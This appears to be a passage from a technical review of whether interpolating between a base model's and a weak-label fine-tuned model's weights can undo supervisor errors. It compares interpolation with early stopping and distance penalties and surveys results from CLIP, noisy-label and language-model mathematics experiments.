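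Mixtures of two models that both relied on shared words had a much lower loss on the misleading pairs than either model alone, but their accuracy did not rise consistently. Mixing apparently reduced confidence in wrong answers without always changing them.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a cue to photographs of objects: a small box whose position depended on the correct label. A network trained on these images learned to use the box's position, while a network trained on the plain images had to use the object itself. The straight line between the two networks had a barrier. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, which does not change what the network computes, did not remove the barrier, but a curved path avoided it.

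Another experiment compared a network trained on images with boxes to the same network after fine-tuning for 100 passes over images without them. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), there was usually no barrier between the two versions, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped using the box. A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, if the box had perfectly predicted the label in the first stage, because the network had then learned nothing about the objects that it could reuse. A related test used just 2,500 plain images for fine-tuning, at a medium learning rate. Afterward, a network that had seen boxes on 60% of its original training images scored 98.4% when the box matched the label and 23.6% when the box's position was random.

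Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks have an unavoidable barrier between them, they must rely on different cues. They do not claim that networks relying on different cues must have such a barrier. Two linear models, for example, never have a barrier between them, whatever cues they use.

Suppose the base model judges an answer by its content, while the weak-label model has learned from its supervisor to judge it by length. If this difference creates a barrier, mixtures near the middle of the path will do badly, and any recovery has to come from mixtures close to one end. If there is no barrier, the reason may be that fine-tuning barely changed the cues the model uses, in which case mixing would have little to restore. Interpolation has a better chance if the base model already represents both content and length, and fine-tuning has mostly changed how much each one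 counts. The network can then behave like a linear model, and a mixture can restore some of content's influence without passing through a barrier.

The evidence for barriers on this path is weaker than it may seem, because most of it compares two separately trained models. Two fine-tuned models can have a barrier between them even if neither has one between itself and the base model, just as a straight line between two valleys can cross a ridge that slopes smoothly down into each. The fine-tuning experiment by Lubana and colleagues does compare a model with its own starting point, but its misleading cue came from the first stage of training and its fine-tuning labels were correct, which is the reverse of the weak-to-strong setup.

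### Early stopping in a linear model

If there is no barrier, the next question is whether a mixture filters out the supervisor's errors better than stopping training early does. This can be answered exactly for a model whose scores are linear in its weights, if gradient descent minimises the squared difference from the weak labels in very small steps. For such a model, we can choose directions in weight space so that training along one does not affect the others.

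Each direction has a strength λ, which measures how much the model's predictions on the training data respond to a change in that direction. Let $w_0$ be the base model's position along one direction and $w_1$ the position that best fits the weak labels. The loss along that direction is $\tfrac12\lambda(w-w_1)^2$ plus a constant. Gradient descent moves $w$ at a rate of $-\lambda(w-w_1)$, so the remaining distance shrinks exponentially:

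$$w(t)=w_0+\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)(w_1-w_0).$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. After time $t$, training has covered a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the distance in each direction. This share is larger in stronger directions, whereas interpolation covers the same share α in every direction.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model something true in a direction with λ = 1 and a supervisor error in a direction with λ = 0.05. If training stops at $t=3$, the model has learned 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, of the truth and 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%, of the error. No point on the straight line matches this model, because interpolation scales both by the same α. Setting α = 0.95 keeps 95% of the error along with 95% of the truth, and lowering α to 0.14 to reduce the error leaves only 14% of the truth.

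A penalty on distance from the base model is a compromise between the two. It adds $\tfrac12\rho(w-w_0)^2$ to the loss, where ρ sets its strength. At the new minimum, the pull of the weak labels balances the pull of the base model:

$$\lambda(w-w_1)+\rho(w-w_0)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=w_0+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}\,(w_1-w_0).$$

With ρ = 0.1, training to the end covers 91% of the distance in the truth direction and 33% in the error direction. (A KL penalty is another way to stay near the base model. It limits changes in the output probabilities instead of the weights.)

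| Method | Setting | Truth learned (λ = 1) | Error learned (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | α = 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| Distance penalty | ρ = 0.053 | 95% | 49% |
| Distance penalty | ρ = 0.1 | 91% | 33% |
| Early stopping | t = 3 | 95% | 14% |

Early stopping has an advantage only when the error is in the weaker direction. If the strengths are swapped, the model at $t=3$ has learned 95% of the error and 14% of the truth.

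To see what this does to predictions, suppose the base model's only error is that it lacks the truth in question, and that this gives it an average squared error of 1. Suppose also that the supervisor's error, once fully learned, costs 0.8. The error of any model in the example is then

$$E=(1-\text{share of truth learned})^2+0.8\,(\text{share of error learned})^2 .$$

| Model | Supervisor error in the weak direction | Supervisor error in the strong direction |
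|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak-label model, fully trained | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best mixture, α = 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Distance penalty, ρ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| Early stopping, t = 3 | 0.02 | 1.46 |

When the supervisor's error is in the weak direction, early stopping removes nearly all of it and works much better than interpolation. When the error is in the strong direction, early stopping is worse than either end of the path, because the model learns most of the error before it learns much of the truth. No other stopping time would help, because the model's error never falls below 0.80, its value after full training. The best distance penalty does hardly any better. Interpolation still lowers the error to 0.44, because its effect doesn't depend on the strengths of the directions.

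If both directions are equally strong, training follows the straight line. Early stopping and a distance penalty then give the same models as interpolation.

The supervisor's random mistakes are likely to be in weak directions. They don't share a pattern, so fitting them takes many small adjustments that each affect few examples. Early stopping should filter them well as long as the truth follows a stronger pattern. But a systematic error can be in a strong direction. For example, length varies widely between answers and is easy for a network to detect, so a model may learn to reject long answers before it learns to check their content. Lubana and colleagues chose the box in their experiment because networks learn an easy cue like this before they learn the objects themselves. Early stopping can also fail without any unusual error if the truth is subtle and slow to learn.

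Interpolation therefore has its clearest advantage over early stopping when the supervisor's errors are systematic and easy to learn. The advantage is lower squared error, and it disappears if the base model shares the supervisor's error. On right-or-wrong questions, the weak-label model's confidence can still cancel this advantage.

### Theory of early stopping with a weak supervisor

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, analysed this filtering with an actual weak supervisor. Their networks have two layers. The first is random and fixed, so training changes only the second, and the model is linear in its trained weights. The supervisor has few units in its first layer and learns from true labels. The student has many more units, is not pretrained, and learns only from the supervisor's labels.

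The student can still beat its supervisor, but only if training stops early. If training continues, a wide enough student will reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. Its misfit is then zero, so the misfit theorem does not guarantee any improvement. Partway through training, the student has covered a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the distance in each direction, as in the example above. At that stage it outperforms the supervisor if the supervisor's errors are mostly in weak directions.

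In this setting, interpolation never produces a model better than the supervisor, although some models along the training route are better. The student starts by predicting zero for every input and ends by matching the supervisor, so interpolating between the two only scales down the supervisor's predictions. Medvedev and colleagues assume that such scaling cannot improve the supervisor, which is true of any least-squares fit to the true labels.

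They also proved a limit on how much early stopping can help. If the squares of the true answers average 1, the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. With a supervisor error of 0.1, the student's error cannot fall below 0.0075.

Geometry explains both results. Each model's predictions can be treated as a point, and the distance between two points measures how much the predictions differ. In each direction, training covers between 0% and 100% of the distance from the starting point to the supervisor, so the student stays inside a sphere whose diameter is the line between them. Interpolation stays on that line, while early stopping can reach points off it that are closer to the truth. If the start is at zero and the supervisor is of the assumed kind, the truth is never inside the sphere, so the student can get no closer to it than the surface.

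A pretrained base model moves one end of that diameter, so the sphere may contain the truth and the limit no longer applies. The proof that interpolation is useless also fails, because the base model's predictions are no longer all zero. The result is therefore good evidence for how early stopping filters errors, but weak evidence against mixing with a base model that already has some ability at the task.

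Similar reasoning may extend beyond linear models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a student that also learns its internal features, trained on labels from a linear supervisor. Part of the proof assumes that training stops at a carefully chosen step. Burns and colleagues measured gains from early stopping in some of their experiments with language models.

### A practical comparison with a distance penalty

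*Building an Open-Vocabulary Video CLIP Model with Better Architectures, Optimization and Data* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compares interpolation with a distance penalty on a real network. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to recognise 400 kinds of human action in videos. They wanted it to learn these actions without losing its ability to recognise others from a description alone. Their method, Open-VCLIP, mixes the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning plus a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights, which they tested at several strengths.

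Open-VCLIP gave the better trade-off on all three test datasets, with higher accuracy on both the 400 training actions and the other datasets. On a test of new action categories, the original CLIP scored 68.1%, ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 65.9%, and Open-VCLIP reached 73.0%.

This seems to conflict with the linear example, in which the penalty filtered weak-direction errors better than interpolation did. But besides interpolating after training, Open-VCLIP trains a randomly chosen mixture of the current and original weights at each step, and it averages the weights from different stages of training. The penalised models had neither addition, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpolating after training. The videos also had ordinary dataset labels, not labels from a weak model, so although fine-tuning could make CLIP forget what it knew, neither method had supervisor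 errors to filter.

The difference in compute does carry over to weak labels. Interpolation needs one training run, after which trying another α takes only a new average and a test. A penalty needs a new training run for every strength ρ. For Wu and colleagues, one run meant 22 passes through the training videos on eight GPUs. Early stopping needs almost as little compute as interpolation, because a single run can save its weights at many points. A developer can therefore test models from both the straight line and the training route after one fine-tuning run, given some storage and the time to evaluate each model.

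## Experiments where the fine-tuning labels were correct

Wortsman and colleagues measured the accuracy of image classifiers fine-tuned on correct labels at 21 values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They named the interpolation method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". At least one mixture was usually more accurate than both the base model and the fine-tuned model. But the gains were small on images like those used for fine-tuning, and some models had none.

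### The curve for CLIP

Most of these experiments used CLIP, which can classify images before any fine-tuning. It turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how well the lists match. To sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, Wortsman and colleagues wrote captions such as "a photo of a lemon" for every category and chose the category whose captions best matched the photograph. The numbers for the captions become the weights of the final layer, so the model at α = 0 can already classify the photographs.

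The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet for 10 passes. They tested the mixtures on ImageNet's test images and on five other sets with a distribution shift, meaning the images differ systematically from the training photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a new attempt to reproduce the original test set. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent for a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16.

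| Test set | Base model | Fine-tuned model | α = 0.5 | Best mixture | Best α | Gain over the better end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 0.65–0.75 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 0.20–0.30 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 0.40 | 4.7 |
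| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 54.6 | 0.25–0.30 | 4.8 |

All six curves rise to a peak and then fall, so they all show recovery. The best mixtures are about 70% fine-tuned on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, where fine-tuning helped, and 20% to 40% fine-tuned where it did harm.

On ImageNet, accuracy rises steeply with α and then flattens. The mixture gains half of fine-tuning's 13-point improvement by α = 0.15 and overtakes the fine-tuned model just before α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, it is 6.9 points above the straight line between the base and fine-tuned models but only 0.4 points above the fine-tuned model, so most of its height above the line is not recovery.

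No single α is best on every test set. At α = 0.7, where accuracy on ImageNet peaks, accuracy on ImageNet-A is 47.4%, which is lower than the base model's.

### Where mixing gained little

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the test with a larger CLIP model and four models from other families. ALIGN and the two BASIC models learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did. The ViT-H model learned by ordinary classification on JFT, a set of 300 million images. The right-hand columns show the average over the five shifted test sets.

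| Model | ImageNet: base | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α | Shifted sets: base | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| ViT-H (JFT) | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
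| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 |

Under distribution shift, the best mixture beat both the base and fine-tuned models in every case, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. On ImageNet, the two CLIP models and BASIC-L showed recovery of 0.4 to 1.3 points. The curves for ALIGN, ViT-H and BASIC-M were trades, or very close to it, because no mixture was more than 0.1 points better than the fine-tuned model, and the mixture at α = 0.5 was 0.6 to 2.5 points worse.

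One possible reason is that fine-tuning damaged the other models less, leaving less to undo. The peak learning rate for ALIGN and ViT-H was one-sixth of CLIP's usual one. The study did not vary the learning rate for those two models, so this explanation is a guess.

The larger CLIP model also did better with mixing on six other classification tasks. At the best α, it gained 0.8 points over the fine-tuned model on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), 1.2 on the similar CIFAR-100, 1.8 on food, 2.0 on cars, 2.6 on scenes and 3.3 on textures. The CIFAR-10 gain looks small because the fine-tuned model's error rate was already only 1.4%, which mixing halved to 0.7% even at α = 0.5. All these gains are over the fine-tuned model, so they count as recovery only if the base model was not already better.

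On YTBB-Robust, a test made of video frames, fine-tuning CLIP's final layer on ImageNet cut accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5%. The mixture at α = 0.5 scored 89.7%, which was 23.2 points above the fine-tuned model, the largest such gain in the study, but still 6.1 points below the base model. The best mixture reached 96.0%, only 0.2 points above the base model. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a second set of video frames, the best mixture beat the base model by 0.6 points.

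### How the researchers explain the gains

Wortsman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the simpler case where fine-tuning changes only the final layer, so interpolating the weights is the same as mixing the outputs. They found that the base and fine-tuned models made quite different mistakes. The two disagreed, with one of them right, more often than two final layers trained on separate halves of ImageNet did.

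They also checked which model's answer the mixture gave at α = 0.5 when the two models disagreed. It gave the base model's answer more often on four of the five shifted test sets, and the fine-tuned model's more often on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores, a measure of its confidence, was larger for the base model under distribution shift and larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Each model was thus more confident on the kind of images it handled better, a condition for mixing by confidence to work.

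If this explanation is right, the two models should not need a shared origin, and another experiment supports that. The researchers averaged the outputs of the original CLIP with those of EfficientNet-B6, a classifier with a different architecture that other researchers had trained separately. Alone, EfficientNet-B6 scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted sets. With CLIP's outputs making up a quarter of the weighted average, the pair scored 87.0% and 72.9%. Weight interpolation cannot combine two different architectures, so all of this gain came from averaging the outputs.

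Complementary mistakes explain the results under distribution shift better than the results on ImageNet. For both CLIP sizes, the best mixture beat the fine-tuned model on ImageNet by just 0.1 points when fine-tuning changed only the final layer, but by 1.3 and 0.9 points when it changed the whole network. This may be because changing every layer did more harm that mixing could undo, or because averaging the inner layers adds something that mixing outputs does not, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

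The best α also depends on the amount of training data. With one labelled example per category, the original CLIP was more accurate than a version with a fine-tuned final layer, and mixtures close to the base model worked best. With more examples, the best α gave more weight to the fine-tuned model.

### Early stopping and running averages on a real network

In the linear model of the previous section, early stopping could filter out a supervisor's errors much better than interpolation. Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolation did better than early stopping on CLIP. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on the shifted sets and varied one training choice at a time: the learning rate, the number of passes, the stopping point, and the strength of a penalty on distance from the base weights. None of these matched the best curve they got by varying α.

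The two results are compatible because the CLIP experiment used correct labels, so there were no supervisor errors for early stopping to filter out. The experiment shows that interpolation is good at limiting forgetting, but it can't show whether interpolation or early stopping removes more label noise.

The CLIP study also clarifies what a running average of the weights does. Such an average updates at every step by the rule

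$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t ,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current set of weights and β, slightly below 1, sets how slowly the average forgets. If it starts at the base model's weights, those weights still have a share of $\beta^T$ after $T$ steps. The result is exactly a mixture of the base model with an average of the later weights, at α = $1-\beta^T$. Varying β moved CLIP along the same curve as varying α.

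With β = 0.999, the base model's share of the running average is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. A running average therefore tests interpolation with the base model only if it starts from the base model's weights and their share shrinks slowly. The failed trial by Burns and colleagues is weak evidence against interpolation unless their average met both conditions.

### Items that both models got wrong

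Lin and colleagues divided each test set into eight groups according to whether the base CLIP model, the fine-tuned model and their mixture classified each image correctly. On all five shifted sets, the mixture correctly classified a substantial share of the images that both other models got wrong.

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, this share was larger than the mixture's whole gain over the better of the two models. That has a consequence for the other items. The gain is a sum:

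$$\text{gain}=\text{both-wrong items corrected}+\text{items regained from the worse model}-\text{items lost from the better model}.$$

If the first term is larger than the total, the mixture must have lost more of the better model's correct answers than it gained from the worse model. For example, if the total gain is 2% of the test set and the items that both models got wrong but the mixture got right make up 3%, then the mixture had a net loss of 1% on the remaining items. So on these two test sets, the mixture beat the better model only because it got some items right that both models had got wrong.

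Lin and colleagues explain this with the mechanism from their dog example, in which the two models rely on different misleading cues. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction are consistent with this explanation, since the base model and the fine-tuned model relied on different features and the mixture used a wider range. The researchers saw the same benefit in a test with coloured digits, where they could control how many misleading cues were present.

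This source of gains may be missing from most weak-to-strong experiments because they use two-way questions, where two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. On ImageNet, two models can choose different wrong answers from its 1,000 categories, so the size of the CLIP gains is a poor guide to what mixing could achieve on two-way questions.

Lin and colleagues also tried to correct the fine-tuned model's overconfidence before mixing. They fine-tuned CLIP with label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below full certainty, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixing these models with the base model gave an average accuracy on the five shifted sets about 1.9 points higher than ordinary WiSE-FT. Similar training might help with weak labels, since mixing in the base model can more easily correct the supervisor's errors if the student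 reproduces them with less confidence.

### When the base model does not know the task

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested CLIP on Camelyon, a dataset of small tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect whether each image shows a tumour. Before fine-tuning, CLIP classified each image by matching it to the caption "a photo of a normal patch" or "a photo of a tumor patch", and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

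The researchers fine-tuned the model on all 302,436 training images or on subsets of 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000. They tested three values of α. The table shows the average results for the three subsets, and its last column shows the midpoint between the values at the two ends.

| Training images | Test images from | Base model | α = 0.5 | Fine-tuned model | Midpoint of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
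| All | Same hospitals | 50.5 | 75.7 | 99.5 | 75.0 |
| All | Different hospitals | 51.6 | 70.6 | 94.3 | 72.9 |
| Small subsets | Same hospitals | 50.5 | 61.3 | 91.2 | 70.8 |
| Small subsets | Different hospitals | 51.6 | 60.0 | 87.7 | 69.6 |

By these measurements, the fine-tuned model was much better than the halfway mixture (α = 0.5) in every row. In three rows, the mixture scored below the midpoint between the base and fine-tuned models, by up to 9.7 points, so choosing one of those two models at random to answer each question would have worked better. A mixture between α = 0.5 and α = 1 might outperform the fine-tuned model, since the researchers tested nothing in that range, but in the first row the fine-tuned model's accuracy was already 99.5%, leaving at most 0.5 points to gain.

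It is unclear why mixing in a base model that performs at chance lowers accuracy so much. If its predictions had low confidence, linear mixing would leave most of the fine-tuned model's answers unchanged. The base model may strongly favour one answer on nearly every image, and this bias would override many correct answers. A model that always answered "tumour" would still score 50%, because Singh and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two categories. The other possibility is a loss barrier between the two models. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

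Singh and colleagues list WiSE-FT as the only method that improved CLIP's robustness on Camelyon at every amount of training data. They chose α by accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals, which gave α = 1. This is plain fine-tuning, so interpolation did not contribute to the improvement.

Mixing can help even when the base model scores low. On iWildCam, a dataset of automatic camera photographs of 182 animal species, the original CLIP averaged only 9.7% accuracy per species in the test by Singh and colleagues, compared with about 0.5% for guessing. Wortsman and colleagues found that mixing clearly improved results on this dataset. They measured F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications, and averaged it over species. On new camera locations, the base model scored 15.5, the fine-tuned model scored 39.9, and the mixture at α = 0.5 scored 46.1.

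The base model's margin above chance is therefore what matters. This is discouraging for much of the weak-to-strong setup, because Burns and colleagues found that most model sizes had poor accuracy before fine-tuning on their tasks with two possible answers. An accuracy of 52% on such a task leaves almost nothing to recover, while 15% on a task with 182 possible answers can be useful.

### Language models trained on mathematics

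The image results carry over to language models in at least one setting. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned models to write out solutions to mathematics problems. Most experiments used the small models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They trained the models for 10 passes over 30,000 problems with worked solutions, reworded from the standard collections GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems).

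These models produce a different solution each time if the next token is drawn at random from their predicted probabilities. Dang and colleagues drew 100 solutions per test problem and measured Pass@1, the probability that a single solution reaches the right answer, and Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K solutions does. If ρ is a model's Pass@1 on a given problem, then

$$\text{Pass@}K=1-(1-\rho)^K .$$

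Pass@1, the counterpart of ground-truth accuracy, kept rising throughout fine-tuning, while Pass@K for larger K peaked early and then fell. The models were settling on one line of reasoning per problem, so extra attempts repeated the same answer.

The researchers mixed the final model's weights with those saved after the first of the 10 passes. A range of mixtures had higher Pass@1 than the final model and higher Pass@K than the early one. An equal mixture worked well on every dataset they tried, and its Pass@1 and Pass@K both rose as the later model trained for longer.

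For K = 2, some algebra shows how Pass@K can fall while Pass@1 rises. Averaged over problems,

$$\text{average Pass@2}=1-\big[(\text{average error})^2+\text{variance of }\rho\big].$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average error is 0.5 and the variance across problems is 0, so its Pass@2 is 75%. A model that always solves one and never solves the other has the same average error but a variance of 0.25, so its Pass@2 is 50%. For larger K, Dang and colleagues proved that a similar expression based on the average error and its variance gives an upper limit on Pass@K.

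Fine-tuning lowered the average error but raised the variance. Sampling tokens more randomly did the reverse, while mixing the weights lowered both. Stopping training when Pass@K peaked gave a lower Pass@1, so as with CLIP, mixing reached a combination of scores that training alone did not. On MATH, the equal mixture also did 5% to 7% better than the final Gemma model when a separate scoring model or a majority vote chose among many solutions.

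This is the closest evidence so far on language models, but the path runs to an early fine-tuned model instead of the base model. The early model had already trained on every problem once, so it had learned the format of the solutions and some of the task, whereas a base model may have learned neither. The result therefore covers only undoing the later part of fine-tuning. If the path continued to the base model, performance could peak in the same region and then drop sharply.

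In another experiment, Dang and colleagues started the interpolation even further from the base model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, for five passes on 114,000 science, coding and mathematics questions. Mixing the final version with the one saved after the third pass again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@K, this time on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions in the training data. The supervisor was therefore a model, but a strong one, and the experiment did not examine how the student handled its mistakes.

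### Reward against retained skills

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) interpolates weights starting from the model before RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to give replies that people prefer, usually by rewarding it with the scores of a second model that predicts those preferences. It can also make the model worse at things it could do before, which is called the alignment tax. The study found a pronounced tax on standard language tasks with OpenLLaMA-3B.

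Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF preserved more of the model's skills for a given amount of reward than a wide range of competing methods. The best trade-off also depended on the layer, so the researchers developed a version that uses different mixing ratios for different layers. This dependence fits the differences between layers that Neyshabur and colleagues found in image classifiers. The researchers also extended their findings to a second model, Mistral-7B.

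This result is best described as a trade-off between reward and skill, since each end of the path is better on one of the two measures. A mixture can balance them very well without beating both ends on either measure. To recover from weak labels, a mixture must beat both ends, because the base model and the weak-label model are compared on a single measure, accuracy on the true answers.

The reward is also an imperfect label, because a model that predicts people's preferences can make errors, and RLHF can teach a language model to exploit those errors. But this study compares reward with forgotten skills, so it does not show whether mixing removes anything wrong that the language model learned from the reward.

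### Why false labels could give a different curve

In all these experiments, fine-tuning harmed the model by making it forget something, narrowing its range of answers, or fitting it to one kind of image. Training on weak labels also rewards the model for wrong answers, which changes where the mistakes occur.

After fine-tuning, CLIP's mistakes were worst on images unlike those in its training data. The base model was more confident than the fine-tuned model on these images, and the mixture often gave the base model's answer. On familiar images, the fine-tuned model was more confident. A weak supervisor's errors affect the same kind of items the student trains on, so if weak-label models behave like CLIP, the mixture will often give the fine-tuned model's answer when the base model is right. The closest comparison in the CLIP study is therefore the ImageNet column, where the best mixtures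 gained between 0 and 1.3 points, rather than the larger gains under distribution shift.

Mixing may also help more when the fine-tuning labels are weak. A model that fits correct labels perfectly has learned no errors on familiar items that mixing could correct, and the fine-tuned CLIP models were already far more accurate than their base models on ImageNet. A weak-label model can be much closer to its base model in accuracy, or even less accurate. There are then more errors that the base model could help correct for each correct answer that mixing could lose.

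Experiments with correct labels cannot show which effect is larger. They also cannot show whether the model forgot an item or learned to get it wrong, because their training data contain no deliberate errors to trace. Telling these two cases apart requires false labels in the fine-tuning data and true labels for the test.

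## Experiments where the fine-tuning labels were wrong

Researchers who add wrong labels on purpose know which labels are wrong, so they can check whether a model has learned them. Some of these errors are random, while others follow a fixed rule, such as labelling every picture with a white corner as an aeroplane. Most of the experiments tested ways of limiting or removing the errors other than interpolation. One interpolated between the base and fine-tuned weights of an image classifier trained with random errors, and found that the model recovered from these errors.

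### How networks memorize wrong labels

A network memorizes a wrong label when it learns to give that label for one training example without learning a rule that applies to others. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network gave the true label for many of the mislabeled images, but it later switched to the wrong labels.

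Some arithmetic shows why a network learns the true pattern before it memorizes wrong labels. Under cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the gap between its label and the model's predicted probability. In a two-way task with 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones, a model that starts at 50% on everything has a gap of 0.5 on each example, so the right labels pull towards the true pattern with a total strength of 40, against 10 for the wrong ones. As the model grows more confident in the pattern, the gap shrinks on the right labels and widens on the wrong ones. At 80% confidence, both sides pull with a strength of 16 (80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8). After that, the loss can fall further only if the network memorizes individual examples.

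Liu and colleagues proved that linear classifiers, not just deep networks, learn the true pattern first and memorize wrong labels later when their inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are training examples.

### What wrong labels do to CLIP

Pretrained models can also memorize wrong labels. In *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on four image datasets with deliberately added label errors. Some errors were random. Others depended on the content of the image, so they followed a pattern a student could learn. The table gives accuracy in percent on true labels at the end of training.

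| Dataset | Base model | 20% random errors | 40% random errors | 60% random errors | 40% image-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 86.7 | 82.6 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 74.1 |
| Stanford-Cars | 60 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 80.6 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 53 | 80.8 | 72.9 | 55.2 | 69.6 |

The base model's figures come from a separate test, in which Wei and colleagues compared CLIP's answers with the training labels. Each figure is the share of correctly labelled training images that CLIP classified correctly before fine-tuning, so it is only roughly comparable with the other columns.

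With 40% of the labels wrong, image-dependent errors did more damage than random ones on all four datasets. Human errors may do even more. On a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by paid annotators, also with about 40% of the labels wrong, fine-tuned CLIP scored 72.4%.

Fine-tuning still improved CLIP's accuracy in every case, but by only about two points on bird images with 60% random label errors. Wei and colleagues did not try interpolating the weights, which has the most potential to help in a case like this, where the original and fine-tuned models are about equally accurate and have learned from very different sources.

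Their comparison of CLIP's answers with the labels also shows that the base model rarely shared the planted errors. Even with 60% of the labels wrong at random, a label that matched CLIP's answer was right more than 99% of the time. With 40% image-dependent errors, the figure was at least 99.7%. These datasets have 100 to 200 categories, so two wrong answers about the same image are seldom the same, whereas on a two-way question they always are. In the invented example at the start, the base model and the supervisor agree on 580 items and are both right on 400, so a label that matches the base model's answer is right only 69% of the time. The base model is therefore a much better check on wrong labels in these image experiments than it would be in most weak-to-strong experiments.

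### Limiting how far the weights move

Wei and colleagues also tried keeping the model close to CLIP by freezing CLIP's weights and training a small number of added ones. This worked better than fine-tuning the whole network when many labels were wrong, but full fine-tuning was better when the labels were correct, by an average of 2.8 points on the car and bird datasets.

Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, tested a method that comes closer to interpolation. It sets a maximum distance from the pretrained weights for each layer. Whenever a training step takes a layer beyond its limit, the method pulls the layer straight back towards its pretrained weights, stopping at the limit. If the limit is 4 units and a layer has moved 5, the pull is the same as interpolating that layer at α = 0.8. Training then continues, so the network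 can adapt to each pull, which it cannot do when the weights are interpolated after training.

Li and Zhang fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning with early stopping, limiting the distance from the pretrained weights raised accuracy by 4.4 points with 20% random label errors, 5.3 with 40%, 6.6 with 60% and 3.1 with 80%. The gains on birds and flowers were smaller, between 0.3 and 2.0 points. A vision transformer with more extensive pretraining gained much more. With 80% random label errors on the indoor scenes, its accuracy rose from 32.1% to 63.0%.

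One of their tests resembles weak supervision, because the labels were predictions from another network trained on separate data. About 25% of these labels were wrong. The distance limit raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.9%, probably because these errors had done less harm than 20% random errors, which left ordinary fine-tuning at 65.0%. A network's mistakes may fall mostly on images that the student would have got wrong anyway. In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, patterned errors did more harm than random ones, so the damage depends on which images are mislabeled as well as on whether the errors follow a pattern.

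### Averaging weights from one training run

Averaging weights can also reduce memorization without including the base model in the average. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) saved a network's weights after every pass through the training data and averaged all the saved sets.

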